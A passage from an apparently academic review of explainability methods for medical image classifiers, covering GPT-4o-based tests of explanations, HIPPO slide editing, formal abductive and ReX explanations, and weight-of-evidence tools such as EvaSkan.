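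AUROC = (share of high-risk patches called high + share of low-risk patches called low) / 2

For example, a reader who recognises 70 per cent of the high-risk patches and 54 per cent of the low-risk ones gets 0.62.

The team compared the detailed explanation with a one-line rival, that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it. They added a reversed version of this rival and a nonsense one, that camels raise the score and cows lower it. The ± figures show how much the result varied when the team repeatedly redrew the patches at random.

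| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 81 patches beyond ±1 | 29 patches beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels and cows | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| One-line, reversed | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| One-line | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Detailed | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |

The nonsense explanation did about as well as guessing, because GPT-4o found no animals and defaulted to the two medium answers. The reversed explanation did worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was following the text even when it contradicted what is known about cancer. These controls make the test more credible. But on the full set, the two serious explanations scored only 0.07 higher than the nonsense one, which is not much more than the random variation in either figure. They did clearly better on the extreme patches, which make up less than a quarter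 of the set.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

The detailed explanation includes everything Jiang and colleagues learned from heat maps and gene activity, yet it predicted the score no better than one line about tumour cells and lymphocytes. Both explanations had an AUROC of 0.62 on the full set. On the 29 extreme patches, their AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.79. About 21 of these patches were high-risk and 8 low-risk, so a different answer on one high-risk patch would change the AUROC by about 0.02, as much as the difference between the two explanations.

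The reversed explanation also gives an idea of the noise in these scores. If GPT-4o had applied the one-line explanation and its reverse consistently, an AUROC of 0.77 for one would have meant 0.23 for the other. The reverse scored 0.11, which is 0.12 lower, and that difference is six times the gap between the rival explanations.

Schirris and colleagues suspect that sorting patches into only "high" and "low" was too coarse. The score rose from 6 to 11 when fat cells appeared among the tumour cells, but both explanations predict a high score wherever there is tumour. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1 for a high score on a tumour patch, and a thousand more such patches would hardly help to distinguish them.

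The tie also raises doubts about whether the detailed explanation is hard to vary, because deleting its mentions of fat, the tumour border and the epithelial–mesenchymal transition loses no predictive power in this test. Someone who values simplicity will prefer the one-line explanation, while someone who values fit with established pathology will probably prefer the detailed one. Inference to the best explanation allows both preferences, but neither is evidence of what this network does.

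Only patches where the two explanations disagree can help decide between them, and the sliding windows provide a little of this evidence. The further rise in score with fat cells supports the detailed explanation, which predicted it. The healthy glands count against the detailed explanation, while the one-line explanation makes no prediction about them. The lymphocyte example counts against both. A revised explanation might be that tumour raises the score, especially next to fat, and that healthy glands raise it too. Schirris and colleagues didn't run the GPT-4o test on such a revision. That test could use only tumour patches and have GPT-4o rank them instead of sorting them into two groups.

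A true explanation could also get a low AUROC because GPT-4o missed the relevant cells. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o is imperfect at interpreting medical images. Models built for pathology would not necessarily do better. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found that one of them, SlideChat, answered 74.8 per cent of the questions in a standard test correctly with the slide and 74.4 per cent without it. The reversed explanation scored 0.11, so GPT-4o's descriptions must have carried some information about the patches, but nobody knows how much they left out.

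### Editing the slide with HIPPO

Removing a feature from a slide, or adding it, is a more direct test than sliding a window past it. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, called HIPPO, in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*. It works on models that treat a slide as an unordered bag of patches, as Jiang's does. Experimenters can remove patches from the bag or add some from another patient and still have a valid input. Tumour was necessary for a positive result if removing the tumour patches turns the result negative, and sufficient if adding them to a healthy slide turns a negative result positive.

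Kaczmarzyk and colleagues first examined models that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. The best one labelled all 129 test slides correctly. The researchers then removed every patch that touched the outlined tumour from the slides with large metastases. The model should have called all of these slides negative, but it called only 59 per cent negative. When they also removed a margin of about a millimetre around the tumour, the figure rose to 86 per cent, so the model had been responding partly to the surrounding tissue. It also missed a single small patch of tumour in 33 of 80 otherwise healthy slides.

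Another of their cases follows Peirce's steps closely. A model missed the cancer on one slide, and its attention map showed high weights on fat. The experimenters suspected that the fat had caused the mistake, and when they removed it, the model labelled the slide correctly. They then added the same fat to other slides that models had labelled correctly. This caused the same model to miss the cancer on 1 of 42 slides, and four other models to miss it on between 1 and 5 slides each. The fat explains the original mistake well, but the experiment gives little support to a general rule that fat makes these models miss tumours.

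They also planted a shortcut by adding blue squares, like a pathologist's pen marks, to every cancer-free slide. A model trained on these slides reached perfect accuracy, and its attention map highlighted the tumours. But removing the tumours did not change its predictions, and only this edit revealed that the plausible map was unfaithful to how the model worked.

To test whether lymphocytes lower the risk that survival models predict, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk patients to high-risk slides. The average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing such patches from low-risk slides raised the predicted risk, but not to the level of the high-risk slides, so other features must also have kept it low. The same experiment on the bowel cancer model could test whether lymphocytes lower the score of a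 whole slide, which the sliding windows left unclear.

HIPPO also has limits. The attention weights in these models add up to 1, so adding patches reduces the weight on those already there, including the tumour, which may explain some of the fall in predicted risk. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also warn that their edited slides may not be biologically realistic, and that the method cannot change anything smaller than a patch. *CPathOGen* (2026) addresses finer detail by generating tissue images with a requested change, checking that the change is present, and recording the effect on the prediction. According to *SCALE* (2026), such methods typically work on small regions, and making a coherent change across a whole slide remains an unsolved problem.

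### One explanation for a whole cohort

With HIPPO, either a person suggests what to edit, or a search finds influential patches and a pathologist interprets them. *SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its suggestions from a list of 25 terms, such as "necrosis" and "lymphocytes". A model trained on pathology images and captions scores how closely each patch matches each term. SAGE averages these scores over each slide, using the attention weights of the survival model it is meant to explain. It then checks across all patients whether a higher average for a term goes with longer or shorter predicted survival.

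Lamane and colleagues applied it to seven cancers, including colon cancer. Overall, necrosis (dead tissue) was most strongly associated with short predicted survival, and "epithelial cells" with long predicted survival. In kidney cancer, the match with endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, correlated with predicted survival at 0.83. This fits earlier findings that kidney cancers with many new blood vessels tend to have a better prognosis.

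Unexpectedly, "hypercellularity", or crowding of cells, was associated with longer predicted survival, although it can be a sign of fast-growing cancer. Lamane and colleagues looked at the patches, found dense groups of immune cells, and suggested that these explained the association. They may be right, but they found this explanation after seeing the result. If it is correct, the term did not identify what a pathologist might assume. Scoring crowded tumour cells and crowded immune cells separately would test this explanation.

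Much of the association remained when Lamane and colleagues gave every patch the same weight instead of using the survival model's attention weights. The attention weights strengthened 75 per cent of the correlations, with an average increase of 0.07 across all pairs of terms and cancers. A correlation may therefore reflect which tissues occur together in these patients, even if the model does not use the named feature. Lamane and colleagues accordingly describe their findings as "hypothesis-generating rather than causal".

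Such explanations are also hard to score. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically written explanations with pathologists' knowledge of 11 tumour classes. Matching each of 989 terms to every patch, much as SAGE does with its 25, scored 0.11 out of 1, while random terms scored 0.09. Making the terms compete, so that only a few could describe each slide, raised the score to 0.50. Like the overlap scores for heat maps, this score measures agreement with experts, so a faithful description of a classifier that relied on pen marks would score very low.

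### What predicting the score shows

If an explanation predicts a model's scores on new and varied patches better than its rivals do, that is evidence that the scores vary with the features it names, but weaker evidence that those features cause the scores. Tumour patches differ from lymphocyte patches in colour, texture and the size of the nuclei, and the network might use any of these. Innani and colleagues reserve the term "causal validity" for cases where changing the feature changes the prediction, and distinguish it from "causability", which is close to plausibility. HIPPO tests causal validity, while the GPT-4o test shows only that descriptions correlate with scores.

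Neither test can show whether the risk score is right. The GPT-4o test uses the model's own score as the reference answer and doesn't use patient survival. If the model rated dangerous tumours as harmless, an accurate description of that mistake would get an excellent AUROC. Schirris and colleagues note that their test is easy to extend to more data because the patches need no labels, but without labels the test cannot detect a wrong score.

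In follow-up of the largest outside group, 1,395 Australians, Jiang and colleagues found that patients with high scores died of their cancer at about three times the rate of those with low scores. After adjustment for age, sex and cancer stage, the ratio fell to 1.4. In a smaller German group, the adjusted ratio was 2.3. In the TCGA patients, the score did not add statistically significant information to the established risk factors, possibly because the follow-up was short or because hospitals had prepared the slides differently. Schirris and colleagues took their 132 patches from the TCGA collection, so even a perfect explanation of the scores on those patches would describe a score whose value is uncertain in those patients.

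The explanation can still suggest which patients to check. If healthy glands raise the score, patients whose slides contain little tumour may get scores that are too high. Someone with survival records could test this by comparing predicted and actual deaths among those patients.

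## The smallest part of an image that is enough for the prediction

With HIPPO, a person picks a piece of tissue, such as the tumour, and checks whether adding it to a healthy slide turns the result positive. A computer can also search an image for such a piece automatically, shrinking it for as long as the output stays the same. The piece that remains is a part of that one image that was enough for the output.

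Researchers disagree about when part of an image is enough for the prediction. Logicians require the output to stay the same whatever the rest of the image contains, within a stated range. A second group, drawing on theories of causation, only requires the output to stay the same when one chosen filler replaces the rest. The second test takes far less computation, but its result depends on the filler.

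### Freeing one feature at a time

The logicians' answer is the formal abductive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to compute it for neural networks. They describe the input as a set C of conditions, one for each feature, such as "pixel 212 has brightness 0.8". F is the network written as constraints, and E is the statement that the network gives the label it actually gave. A subset S of C is sufficient if

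S ∧ F ⊨ E

which means that every input meeting the conditions in S gets the same label. S must also be minimal, so that dropping any one condition would let in at least one input with a different label. It is always consistent with F, because the original image satisfies both.

The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, then goes through the features one at a time. It frees a feature and runs a solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of constraints. The solver looks for an input that keeps all the values still fixed but gets a different label. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature stays free. If it finds one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed while many others were fixed is still needed after some of those become free. An image of 784 pixels therefore takes 784 calls to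 the solver.

The solver needs the network written as constraints. The most common type of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues give each neuron a yes-or-no variable that records which of the two cases applies. The arithmetic is linear within each case, so standard optimisation software can work through the combinations.

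### A lesion with two explanations

Suppose a classifier for skin lesions uses four features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: an irregular border (a), several colours (b), an ink mark on the skin (c) and a large diameter (d). It calls a lesion malignant if

3a + 2b + 2c + d − 4 > 0

One patient has a small lesion with an irregular border, several colours and an ink mark, so a = b = c = 1 and d = 0. The sum is 3 and the label is "malignant". If the algorithm frees the features in alphabetical order, it goes through these steps:

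| Feature it tries to free | Features still fixed | Lowest possible sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, irregular border | b, c, d | 0 | Fix a again |
| b, several colours | a, c, d | 1 | Leave b free |
| c, ink mark | a, d | −1 | Fix c again |
| d, large diameter | a, c | 1 | Leave d free |

The explanation is {a, c}, the border and the ink. If the algorithm tries c before b, it frees the ink instead and ends with {a, b}, the border and the colours. Both sets are sufficient, but removing any member from either would make it insufficient. The set {b, c} is not sufficient, because without an irregular border the sum could be exactly 0.

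A dermatologist who receives {a, b} will probably be satisfied, since she looks for irregular borders and mixed colours herself. She should be alarmed if she receives {a, c}, because c is ink that a colleague drew on the skin. Both explanations are provably correct for the same classifier and the same lesion, and which one she receives depends only on the order of deletion.

Erasing the ink would not change this patient's label, since the sum would still be 1. But if a second patient has a small lesion with an irregular border, a single colour and an ink mark, erasing the ink lowers the sum from 1 to −1 and changes the label. The explanation {a, b} is true of the first patient but does not reveal this shortcut. To find it, the dermatologist would need a list of all the minimal sets. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their method can produce several, though an image may have an enormous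 number of them.

If the first patient's biopsy turns out to be benign, both explanations remain valid, because the formula doesn't include the biopsy result. The set {a, b} guarantees that the classifier will label as malignant every lesion with an irregular border and several colours, including the benign ones. Someone could check the classifier by collecting past lesions with those two features and counting how many turned out to be cancer. That count would be the evidence about the patient, and the explanation would only identify which lesions to count.

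### From four features to 784 pixels

Ignatiev and colleagues tried their method on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. An explanation took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64 per cent of the pixels.

A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest sufficient set. The smallest is much harder to find, and the solvers never found one for an image of a digit within an hour. They found both kinds of set for a table of breast cancer cases with nine features each. The minimal sets averaged 5.15 features and the smallest 4.86, so the extra work reduced the size only slightly.

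The order of deletion was visible in the pictures. The algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the digit and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but concede that it gives no reasonable hint why the network chose that label. When they freed the pixels far from the centre first, the results looked more sensible. But every order gives a valid explanation, so choosing the order with the best-looking picture makes the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

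None of the printed explanations for the digit 1 followed the shape of the digit. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so the explanations had to include pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3. Explanations of medical images would probably contain a lot of normal-looking tissue, because an explanation that guarantees the prediction has to rule out every other label.

### Guarantees against small changes

Later work mostly weakens the guarantee to make it affordable. A distance-restricted explanation lets each free pixel change only by a small amount, ε. With x as the original image and x′ as an altered one, a set S is sufficient if

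f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the brightness of a free pixel at 0.60 can only vary between 0.55 and 0.65, so the pixel cannot turn black.

A minimal explanation can miss a shortcut when only small changes to the image are permitted. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier depends entirely on a bright drain. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05 cannot erase the drain, so the label may stay the same even when every pixel is free to change. The minimal explanation is then the empty set, which omits the drain even though painting it out would reverse the label.

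Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *FAME* that an explanation can be empty in this way, and they average their results only over images whose labels are not already secure against small changes. A distance-restricted explanation consists of the pixels that must stay fixed so that faint noise in the other pixels cannot change the label. This is useful to know about a network, but it is usually not what a radiologist wants to know when asking why a film scored 0.94.

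### Making the guarantee cheaper

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, save time by running most of the checks on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the error this introduces, so the small network outputs a range of scores for each label that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score in the chosen label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

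In a toy example, the network chooses the second of two labels. With two features fixed, the reduced network, in which some neurons are merged, gives the first label a range of 12 to 28 and the second a range of 31 to 59. The ranges don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient for the prediction. With only one feature fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the feature might or might not be sufficient. The algorithm then splits some of the merged neurons again and gets 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the one feature is sufficient.

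This cut the average time for a handwritten digit from 208 to 122 seconds. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, it fell from about 31 to 20 minutes, and for traffic signs from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. Bassan and colleagues also checked two faster methods that look for sufficient pixels by sampling instead of proof. One of them, Anchors, took about a second per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the photographs.

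FAME saves time by freeing many pixels at once, but pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the lesion example, the patient's sum is 3 and has to stay above 0. Freeing either b or c could lower it by 2, which is safe, but freeing both could lower it to −1. FAME therefore calculates the most that freeing each pixel could reduce the label's lead over its rivals, then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping the total possible reduction smaller than the lead. In a real network these reductions are pessimistic estimates, so FAME may keep a pixel it could have freed, but it never frees one that it shouldn't. It repeats the calculation after each round, when the estimates are tighter.

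On small networks for digits and traffic signs, this took between 5 and 9 seconds per image on a laptop-class processor, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for the best earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network for CIFAR-10, with two of the building blocks that larger image classifiers use by the dozen. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and could not prove that its explanations were minimal. It freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in its main stage but only 241 in the complete procedure, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. In both cases, more than half of the picture remained in the explanation.

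Many medical classifiers shrink their images to 224 by 224 pixels, which is still 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph has. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, 32 minutes would become 26 hours. It would probably grow faster, because the networks are also larger and the estimates get looser with depth.

### Medical data in tables

These scaling experiments use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, none of them medical. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) applies formal abductive explanations to diagnosis, but with tabular data. One of its data sets describes 569 breast tumours using measurements of cell nuclei taken from digitised images of needle samples. The classifiers receive only these measurements, reduced to eight yes-or-no features.

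Sonna and Grastien first look for a critical property, a combination of features that occurs only in patients with a positive diagnosis. To check whether a classifier needs this property, they search, for each patient who has it, for a sufficient set of features that leaves it out. If they find one, the classifier could have reached its label without the property, and they count the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning. For the lesion, this test would show that the classifier needs the irregular border but not the ink, because {a, b} is sufficient. The result doesn't depend on the order of deletion, which makes the test more informative than a single minimal set.

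On the breast data, all three classifiers labelled every such patient as positive, but even the best of them relied on the critical property in only about 14 per cent of cases. On a heart disease table, the figure was over 94 per cent for the best classifier. Sonna and Grastien suggest that the difference may arise because they used clinical thresholds to convert the heart measurements to yes or no, but split the breast measurements at the median.

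There seems to be a more serious problem with the breast data. The critical property combines a low texture value with few concave points, meaning few dents in the outline of the nucleus. Sonna and Grastien describe this as sufficient for a diagnosis of cancer, yet smooth and regular nuclei usually suggest a benign tumour. They count 357 positive cases, and standard descriptions of this data set list 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones, so the "positive" patients were probably the ones without cancer. If so, every abductive explanation in the experiment is still valid, because swapping the names of the two labels does not affect the logic.

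### Explanations made of similarities

Single pixels mean little to a doctor, so some researchers look for sufficient sets among larger features that the network computes before making its prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani et al., 2025) does this for networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical image parts from the training data. Such a network scores how strongly each prototype appears in the image and computes a weighted sum of these scores. The user is usually shown the prototypes with the highest scores as an explanation of the label.

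Their example is a network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins:

| Prototype | Score in this image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the network shows only its top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal beak. But in another image the emperor beak might score 6 and the neck patch 7, with everything else unchanged. The royal beak would still score highest, so the explanation would be the same, even though emperor would win by 137 to 115.

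An abductive latent explanation adds prototypes until this can no longer happen. Here the top two are enough. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores above 3, the total for emperor is at most 81 in the worst case, against 95 for royal. The neck patch is a sign of an emperor penguin, so its low score is evidence against emperor and belongs in the explanation. Doctors reason the same way when they cite the absence of a finding, but a display of only the strongest matches omits such evidence.

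Soria and colleagues computed these explanations for seven collections of ordinary images, including birds, cars and pets. The ten strongest prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee the label, except on handwritten digits. For a network that classifies 200 bird species, an explanation needed 239 prototypes on average. They conclude that the usual short explanations of such networks are misleading, and that the sufficient ones are too long for people to use.

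The method needs no solver, but it can still be slow. Soria and colleagues don't give times per image, and one of their three variants exceeded a two-day limit on the higher-resolution collections. The network doesn't name its prototypes. Names such as "royal beak" are for the reader's convenience, and a person has to guess what each prototype stands for. The proof does not cover that guess, which is an abduction in Peirce's sense.

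Wrong labels needed longer explanations on average than correct ones, with 352 prototypes against 217 for the birds and 62 against 37 for CIFAR-10. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length could serve as a measure of uncertainty. An explanation would then give evidence about whether the label is right, through its length rather than its content. They report only averages, so it is unclear how often a correct label would also have a long explanation.

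### Responsibility and the ReX algorithm

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition that works on photographs of normal size. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which the network still gives the original label when a fixed filler value replaces all the other pixels. Checking whether a set is sufficient takes one run of the network, whereas the logicians' definition requires a proof covering every possible value of the other pixels.

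Each pixel also gets a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. A pixel that is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1, one that needs at least three others has 1/4, and one that belongs to no explanation has 0.

Calculating this exactly would mean testing every subset of the pixels, so Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, approximates it. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on combinations of masked and unmasked rectangles. If two rectangles together keep the label and neither does alone, each gets a responsibility of 1/2. ReX then cuts up one of the two while leaving the other visible, swaps their roles, and continues until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fell, ReX repeats the procedure with new random cuts, often 20 times or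 more, and averages the results. Finally, it masks the whole image and restores pixels, the most responsible first, until the network gives the original label again.

The pixels it has restored by then are sufficient, though they may not be minimal. On standard collections of photographs, they made up 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average, compared with 64 per cent in the digit explanations from Ignatiev and colleagues. The images and networks differed greatly, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since preserving a label against one filler takes far fewer pixels than preserving it against all possible fillers.

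ReX needs no access to the network's weights, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product. It also checks its answer on the network itself, whereas LIME relies on its simpler model. But an image can have several explanations. In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, the rear tyre is enough for a network to label an image "bus", and so is the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one. If a chest film shows both a drain and a lung edge, and either is enough for the prediction, ReX might return only the lung edge, and a radiologist would have no reason to suspect that the drain was also enough.

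### What the filler does to the answer

For the lesion classifier, the result depends heavily on the filler, which replaces the patient's value for each feature outside the chosen set. The first filler below is a lesion with none of the four features. The second, which the classifier labels as benign, is a large lesion of several colours with a regular border and no ink. The third has all four features.

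| Filler (a, b, c, d) | Explanations | Responsibility of border | of colours | of ink | of diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | {a, b} and {a, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | {a} and {c} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first filler, the colours matter as much as the ink. With the second, the ink alone is enough for "malignant" and the colours have no responsibility, because the filler already has several colours. With the third, the classifier calls even the fully masked lesion malignant, so none of the patient's features are needed for that prediction. The rows differ but are all correct, because each shows what about this lesion was enough to make the classifier call it malignant when the alternative was that particular filler.

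With photographs, people often fill the covered part with black or grey, which leaves a hole in the image. Chockler and colleagues defend masking on the ground that covering one part of an image leaves the other pixels unchanged, just as a person standing in front of a bus does. Even with those pixels unchanged, the network may react to the hole. A radiograph with a flat grey rectangle across the lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles an intact one. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier teams found constant values, noise and blurring unsuitable for medical images, and used other networks to generate realistic tissue as the filler.

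### Three fillers in a brain scan

Navaratnarajah and colleagues extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and tried it on a network that detects strokes. They used magnetic resonance images from 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, training a standard ResNet-18 network on most of them and testing it on 124. The network classified 97 per cent of the test cases correctly. Cutting a three-dimensional block along every axis would give eight pieces and up to 256 combinations to test, so ReX cuts along two randomly chosen axes and gets four pieces, as in a flat image.

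The team compared three fillers. With the value 0, the explanations overlapped the stroke lesion or lay close to it. With patches from a healthy person's scan, they were in a different part of the brain. With the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans, the program produced nothing that the team could interpret. The paper illustrates these results with one patient and doesn't report how often each occurred. Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that a large-scale evaluation remains to be done.

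They suggest that the healthy filler may have revealed a more complex set of brain regions behind the network's decision, and that such findings could lead to new biological insights. It is at least as likely that these regions reflect differences in how the scans were made and processed. The stroke scans apparently all came from one public collection, ATLAS, and the healthy ones from another, IXI, so any trace of the scanners or the image processing would predict the label. The team aligned both collections to the same template brain, which reduces differences in position, but differences in contrast or noise could remain. The 97 per cent accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test scans came from the same two collections.

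With the healthy filler, the program looks for a piece of the patient's scan that makes the network predict a stroke when placed in an otherwise healthy brain. The lesion should be such a piece if the network recognises lesions, whereas a piece from almost anywhere might do if it recognises the scanner. An explanation away from the lesion is therefore more probable if the network uses a shortcut, so finding one raises the odds of a shortcut. It doesn't prove that there is one, because the lesion may also be sufficient and the program may have missed it.

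### Overlap with a doctor's outline

Navaratnarajah and colleagues chose stroke partly because they could compare the explanations with the lesion. The explanations overlapped the lesion best when the filler was 0. But the network was the same with all three fillers, so the better overlap can't mean that it relied more on the lesion. If the filler is chosen for its overlap, the overlap is no longer evidence that the network relies on lesions, because that choice makes a good score likely whether or not it does.

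In the skin lesion example, suppose a dermatologist marks the border and the colours as the medically relevant features. The explanation {a, b} matches her choice exactly and gets a Dice score of 1, while {a, c} gets 0.5. A developer who tries several orders of deletion and keeps the explanation with the best score will always report {a, b} and never the ink, although the classifier gives the ink as much weight as the colours.

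As with the mammogram heat maps, a low overlap doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Chockler and colleagues credit ReX because its explanations include less of the background than rival tools' do, but this is a fair measure only if the networks ignore the background. They agree that a good explanation reveals what a model uses, even if a person would not find it intuitive.

Two tests could show more directly than an outline what the stroke network relies on. The team could paste only the lesion from a patient's scan into a healthy person's scan and see whether the network predicts a stroke, then do the same with an undamaged piece of the same patient's brain. If the network also predicted a stroke from the undamaged piece, it would be responding to something other than the lesion. The team could also run the network on scans of healthy volunteers taken on the same machines as the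 stroke patients' scans. If the network relies on the scanner, it should predict strokes in many of the volunteers.

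## Evidence for and against each diagnosis in skin cancer images

Minimal pixel sets and ReX identify the part of an image that was enough for a network's label. A dermatologist looking at a dark patch on someone's back wants to explain what produced the patch, and her hypotheses are diagnoses. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a decision aid should help her with this inference by giving her the evidence for and against each diagnosis she is considering, rather than recommending one and defending it. He calls this evaluative AI.

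### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when unsure of it, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people may prefer Prudence even if Prudence's help doesn't improve their decisions.

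In Miller's view, most explainable AI resembles Bluster. An explanation of why the answer was melanoma rather than a harmless mole gives reasons against a mole but none for one, so a doctor who suspects a mole learns little about whether she is right. Some designers make the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, which Miller compares to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion.

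He points out that ordinary explanations help a doctor make abductive inferences about the tool. They help her make such inferences about the patient only indirectly, by giving her a reason to trust or distrust the output.

Miller bases his alternative on field studies by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each in turn. He also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

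His mock-up for skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as reasonably likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, she sees that the lesion's colour, its location on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. The lesion's asymmetry, itching and recent colour change count against it. She can then look up the evidence on melanoma in the same way.

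Miller thinks this suits only fairly high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. That may exclude a clinic where one doctor checks dozens of moles in a morning.

### Weight of evidence

Miller's paper leaves open how a network would produce such evidence from a photograph. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, do it by finding recognisable features, which they call concepts, and giving each one a weight of evidence. For evidence e and hypothesis h, the weight is

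log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. It is positive for evidence that favours the hypothesis, negative for evidence against it, and zero for evidence that makes no difference. The logarithm lets the contributions of several features be added instead of multiplied.

In an invented example, a lesion has an irregular border and a uniform colour, and the hypothesis is melanoma.

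| Finding | Probability if melanoma | Probability if not | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | +1.39 |
| Uniform colour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2 | +0.69 |

If 10 per cent of lesions like this are melanomas, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 9 before the doctor sees the evidence and 2 to 9 afterwards, a probability of about 18 per cent. Melanoma is still unlikely, even though the evidence favours it. She may want a biopsy because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, but the weight of evidence doesn't account for that difference.

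The row for both findings is based on the assumption that they are independent, meaning that a melanoma with an irregular border is as likely as other melanomas to have a uniform colour. The same must be true among lesions that are not melanomas, which is harder to believe because they are a mixture of different diseases. Le and colleagues describe their model as a naive Bayes method, which is named for this assumption.

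The assumption can matter a lot. An online supplement to the group's skin cancer study, *Domain 2*, lists seven features, two of which are labelled "irregular pigmentation" and a third "dark irregular pigmentation". If each of these three had a ratio of 4, multiplying them would give 64 and raise a 10 per cent probability of melanoma to 88 per cent. But if all three respond to the same dark patch, the combined ratio should be about 4 and the probability about 31 per cent.

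The weights also leave out how common each diagnosis is. Suppose the only alternative to melanoma in the example is an ordinary mole. The mole's total weight is then −0.69, against +0.69 for melanoma, so choosing the diagnosis with the highest total means choosing melanoma, even though the lesion has an 82 per cent chance of being a mole. The diagnosis with the highest total is certain to be the most probable only if all the diagnoses were equally probable to begin with. Le and colleagues met this condition by balancing their data, with 1,000 training images and 20 test images for each of seven diagnoses. Clinics see more moles than melanomas, so the doctor has to supply the starting probabilities.

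### What a user of EvaSkan sees

Le and colleagues built their method into a web application called EvaSkan, short for Evaluative Skin Cancer. The user uploads a dermatoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the lesion) or chooses one of three examples, then selects one of the seven diagnoses as her hypothesis.

EvaSkan then shows the features that count for and against that diagnosis. For each feature, it marks the relevant area on her image, gives a numerical weight, and shows five training images with the same feature marked. She can select another diagnosis to see the weights for that one, but EvaSkan never recommends which to choose.

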